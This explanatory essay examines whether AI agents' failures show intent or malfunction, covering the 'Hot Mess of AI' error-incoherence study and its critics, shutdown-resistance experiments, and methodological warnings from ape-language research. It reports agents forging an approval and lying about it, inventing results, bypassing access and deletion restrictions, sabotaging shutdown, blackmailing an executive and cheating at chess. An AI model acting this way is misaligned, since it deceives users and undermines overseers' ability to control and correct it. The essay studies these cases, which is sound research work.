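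Some researchers describe the line between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals as inherently blurred. An agent that deletes the wrong files may have a conflicting objective, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten what the user said. These researchers expect the innocent explanations to become less plausible as models become more capable.

Malfunction can be hard to tell from intent. In one incident, Claude wrote a message approving the deployment of a website, deployed the site, and then told the user that the approval had come from the user. This looks like forgery followed by a lie, but we would expect the same behavior from an agent that had lost track of who wrote which part of the conversation and believed it had permission.

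Several of the agents admitted wrongdoing when users confronted them. One said it had invented results "so you'd stop being angry". Such admissions are weak evidence of intent, because a model that tends to agree with its user might confess to a motive it never had. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also warn that models' written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives their behaviour, and they put more trust in incidents where the evidence is the agent's actions.

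By that standard, the hardest incidents to excuse are those in which agents got around a restriction. An agent that had lost its access to the chat service Discord took over another agent's account and kept posting. Another was blocked from deleting files and found an unblocked way to delete them. Ignorance of the restriction probably doesn't explain these actions, but something other than hostility could. An agent that pursues its task and gives little weight to restrictions would do the same, much like the self-interested teammate who used the left chute because it was nearer. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that specialist coding models may have acquired an implicit goal of writing code. Finding out whether an agent breaks rules only when they obstruct its task would take a record of its errors over many tasks, because a single screenshot can't show this.

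### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An experimenter can run an AI agent on the same task many times from the same starting point, which is impossible with a human colleague. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this to ask whether models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

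Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model fails in the same way every time and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction.

The researchers usually took at least 30 samples per question or task. They used multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs checked by automatic tests, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

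In every setting, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions take more reasoning, the researchers also split answers to the same question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was more inconsistent, although about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, larger models' errors were less consistent, but that trend was noisy.

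Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. The chute example shows how far this conclusion holds. Scoring a left load as an error of 1 and a right load as 0 gives the same squared-error measure that the researchers used for software repairs, where they scored each automatic test instead of each load.

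| Teammate | Share of left loads | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, β = 2 | 0.119 | 0.014 | 0.105 | 0.88 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Cooperative, false map | 0.881 | 0.776 | 0.105 | 0.12 |
| Hostile, β = 2 | 0.881 | 0.776 | 0.105 | 0.12 |
| Hostile, sabotages one load in ten at random | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.90 |

Inconsistent errors are evidence against an agent being the steady saboteur in the fourth row. They don't rule out sabotage, because the saboteur in the last row, which hides its sabotage among good work, has the most inconsistent errors of all. Consistent errors don't distinguish the steady saboteur from the friend with the false map, because their scores are identical.

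Language models often make the third kind of error. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied cases where a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. These errors often differ between models, so the researchers improved detection by adding evidence from a second model's internal activity. At the chutes, this would be like consulting a teammate that had learned the layout elsewhere. The comparison could reveal that the first teammate was using the wrong chute, but not whether it knew the chute was wrong.

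Combining repeated attempts has a similar limit. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same. If the observer at the chutes took a majority vote of three attempts at each load, the error rate would fall from 12% to 4% for an ordinary friend but rise from 88% to 96% for a friend with a false map. An enemy's rate would rise by the same amount.

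### Objections to the hot mess study

RobertM (2026) soon criticized the study on the forum LessWrong, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He objected that error-incoherence is only a ratio, so a model that almost never errs can score close to 1 and still pursue its goals very effectively, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores 0. He also argued that small models' bias came from lack of ability rather than from having the wrong goal, and that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. He added that the study largely assumes away deceptive schemers. That objection seems right for most of the tasks, since a scheming model would gain little by getting a science question wrong.

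In a reply under the post, a member of the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. The team member suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence", say its relationship with model intelligence is inconsistent, and call the result for long tasks their most robust finding.

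*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions that finding too. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long one could justify any of them. The correlation between longer reasoning and more varied answers would then come from the questions, whatever the model was like. The experiment that compared answers to the same question doesn't rule this out. An observer could still use the correlation to predict what failures on similar tasks will look like, but has less reason to expect it on other kinds of work.

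Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that bias can come from a model departing from its training objective or from an objective that didn't match what its developers wanted. They believe the second source was negligible in their tasks, but expect it to be the main source of bias in capable models with badly specified objectives. Such a model would reliably make the same harmful choice because its training had rewarded that choice.

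*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a way to tell why an agent failed. The agent may have lost track of something it read earlier, never looked for information it needed, or understood the situation and chosen badly. To test for lost information, the experimenter repeats that information just before the decision and reruns the task. To test for missing information, the experimenter gives the agent an explicit way to ask for more. The post attributes any failure that persists after both changes to the agent's values. It predicts that few failures will persist, but reports no results.

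Both changes resemble telling the teammate which chute is right, and they have the same weaknesses. An agent that lacks the skill for a task would still fail after both, so the remaining failures aren't purely a matter of values. A schemer might also behave well after being reminded, because a reminder suggests that somebody is watching.

### Resistance to shutdown

Palisade Research gave models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even when its instructions told it to comply. Many readers took this as a sign of a drive to survive. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether ambiguous instructions could explain the behaviour instead. The team built a similar environment, varied the instructions, and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro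 1,000 times on each version.

| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| It may get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after it has finished the problems | 100% |

The team counted any response other than immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply. The 93% failure rate in the first row therefore includes attempts to submit answers early, save work or interfere with the shutdown. Under each of the last three versions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini didn't resist in any of 500 runs.

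When Gemini failed to comply with the shutdown despite an advance warning, its written reasoning cited the need to finish its task or save its progress. In 89% of those runs, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. The team concludes that the model was trying to do what it thought the user wanted, and that conflicting instructions had made the user's wishes unclear.

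These results count heavily against a strong survival drive. If such a drive made a model resist in even 1% of runs despite clear instructions, the chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs would be about 1 in 23,000. A drive that caused resistance in an average of one run in 1,000 would go undetected 37% of the time, and this test could never detect a drive that clear instructions always override. As with the reversed planner and reward function, different combinations of goal and planner can produce the same behaviour.

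Palisade's attempt to clarify the instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than theirs. They take this as further evidence that behaviour depends on wording, and don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere. Even if an agent means no harm, a user who has to find the right words to make it stop has a serious problem.

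Some commenters on the post thought that even the innocent explanation was worrying, because an agent that resists shutdown to finish its maths problems has worked out that it can't reach its goal if someone turns it off. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same things, such as staying in operation. One commenter argued that explicit instructions had merely outweighed this reasoning, and that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action an agent might find useful. The reply was that an agent which takes its goals from its instructions is much easier to control than one with a lasting goal of its own, because the instructions can also set limits. The two sides largely agreed on why Gemini had resisted, but disagreed about how dangerous that kind of motive is.

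Another commenter quoted an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned, in a fictional scenario, that a newer system would replace it and that an executive was having an affair. Most of the models tested blackmailed the executive even when they had no explicit goal and had been told that the replacement shared their goals, so conflicting instructions can't explain the blackmail. Some models reasoned that self-preservation was critical, while others distrusted the description of the new system. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including an inherent desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the fictional company's interests and suspicion of the scenario.

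### A warning from research on apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and observers took this as a new phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. He also proposed that the animals signed almost at random until they got food or tickles. Until then, researchers had not compared the apes' signing with what random signing would produce.

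Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that many studies of scheming compare a model with perfect behaviour, although a model can fall short of perfection through randomness or factual error. In one experiment on cheating at chess, researchers defined hacks to include unexpected moves because these might be meant to confuse the opponent, but they might also just be bad moves. In a study of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), the researchers had instructed or trained the models to underperform, so the results could simply show that models do as they are told.

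They also suggest a control for shutdown experiments, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better. If the model wavered between them, nobody would infer a threat to humanity, yet the conflict has the same form as one between finishing a task and shutting down. Comparing the two cases would show how much of the resistance to shutdown comes from conflicting instructions of any kind.

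The paper accepts that o3 tried to cheat at chess, because the model attempted to rewrite the positions of the pieces in 74% of games. It also doesn't claim that scheming is impossible. It recommends that researchers report how often a behaviour occurs, include control conditions and state in advance what would count as evidence.

Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. This explanation is harder to test than their others because it could account for almost any bad behaviour. It therefore needs a prediction of its own, such as that the behaviour will disappear when the scenario is less dramatic. Even if the explanation is correct, an agent with real access can still do harm while playing a villain, for example by deleting files.

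*Scheming in the wild* is partly a response to this criticism. Its incidents come from ordinary use, not from scenarios that experimenters wrote to produce bad behaviour. But the study still has no control sample of comparable tasks in which an agent could have schemed and didn't. Its evidence also consists of striking episodes that users chose to post, much like the stories about Washoe.

### AI models as observers

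An AI model judged the evidence in *Scheming in the wild*, so its assumptions about rational behaviour matter too. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 with a large set of real human decisions. The models' predictions followed expected value theory, which weighs each outcome by its probability, more closely than people's actual choices did.

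People make a similar mistake about one another. When Liu and colleagues asked models to infer things about a person from that person's choices, the models' inferences correlated highly with those of human participants. The models had apparently learned how people expect others to behave. An AI observer's agreement with human judges is therefore only limited reassurance, because both may be making the same error. This also applies to the check on Claude Opus 4.6, although it judged AI agents, not people.

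The problem seems to persist in models newer than those of 2024. *AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are* (Priyadarshini) reports a later study in which models misjudged people's behaviour in strategic situations because they expected too much rationality. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models' own choices with experiments designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people on tasks about preferences, but advanced large models frequently gave the rational answer on tasks about beliefs. If such a model expected its teammates to reason as it does, it would underestimate how often they hold false beliefs, which is the mistake that leads to false accusations.

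People expect an AI agent's abilities to fit together as a person's do. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research in which people saw some of a language model's answers and predicted where else it would succeed. Their predictions were less accurate than the ones they made about other people, because the models' strengths and weaknesses don't follow human patterns of expertise. A human engineer who can rebuild a database can also follow an instruction not to delete it, so deleting it anyway looks deliberate. An AI agent may manage the harder task and fail at the easier one, so an observer who judges it by human standards will be too quick to see intent.
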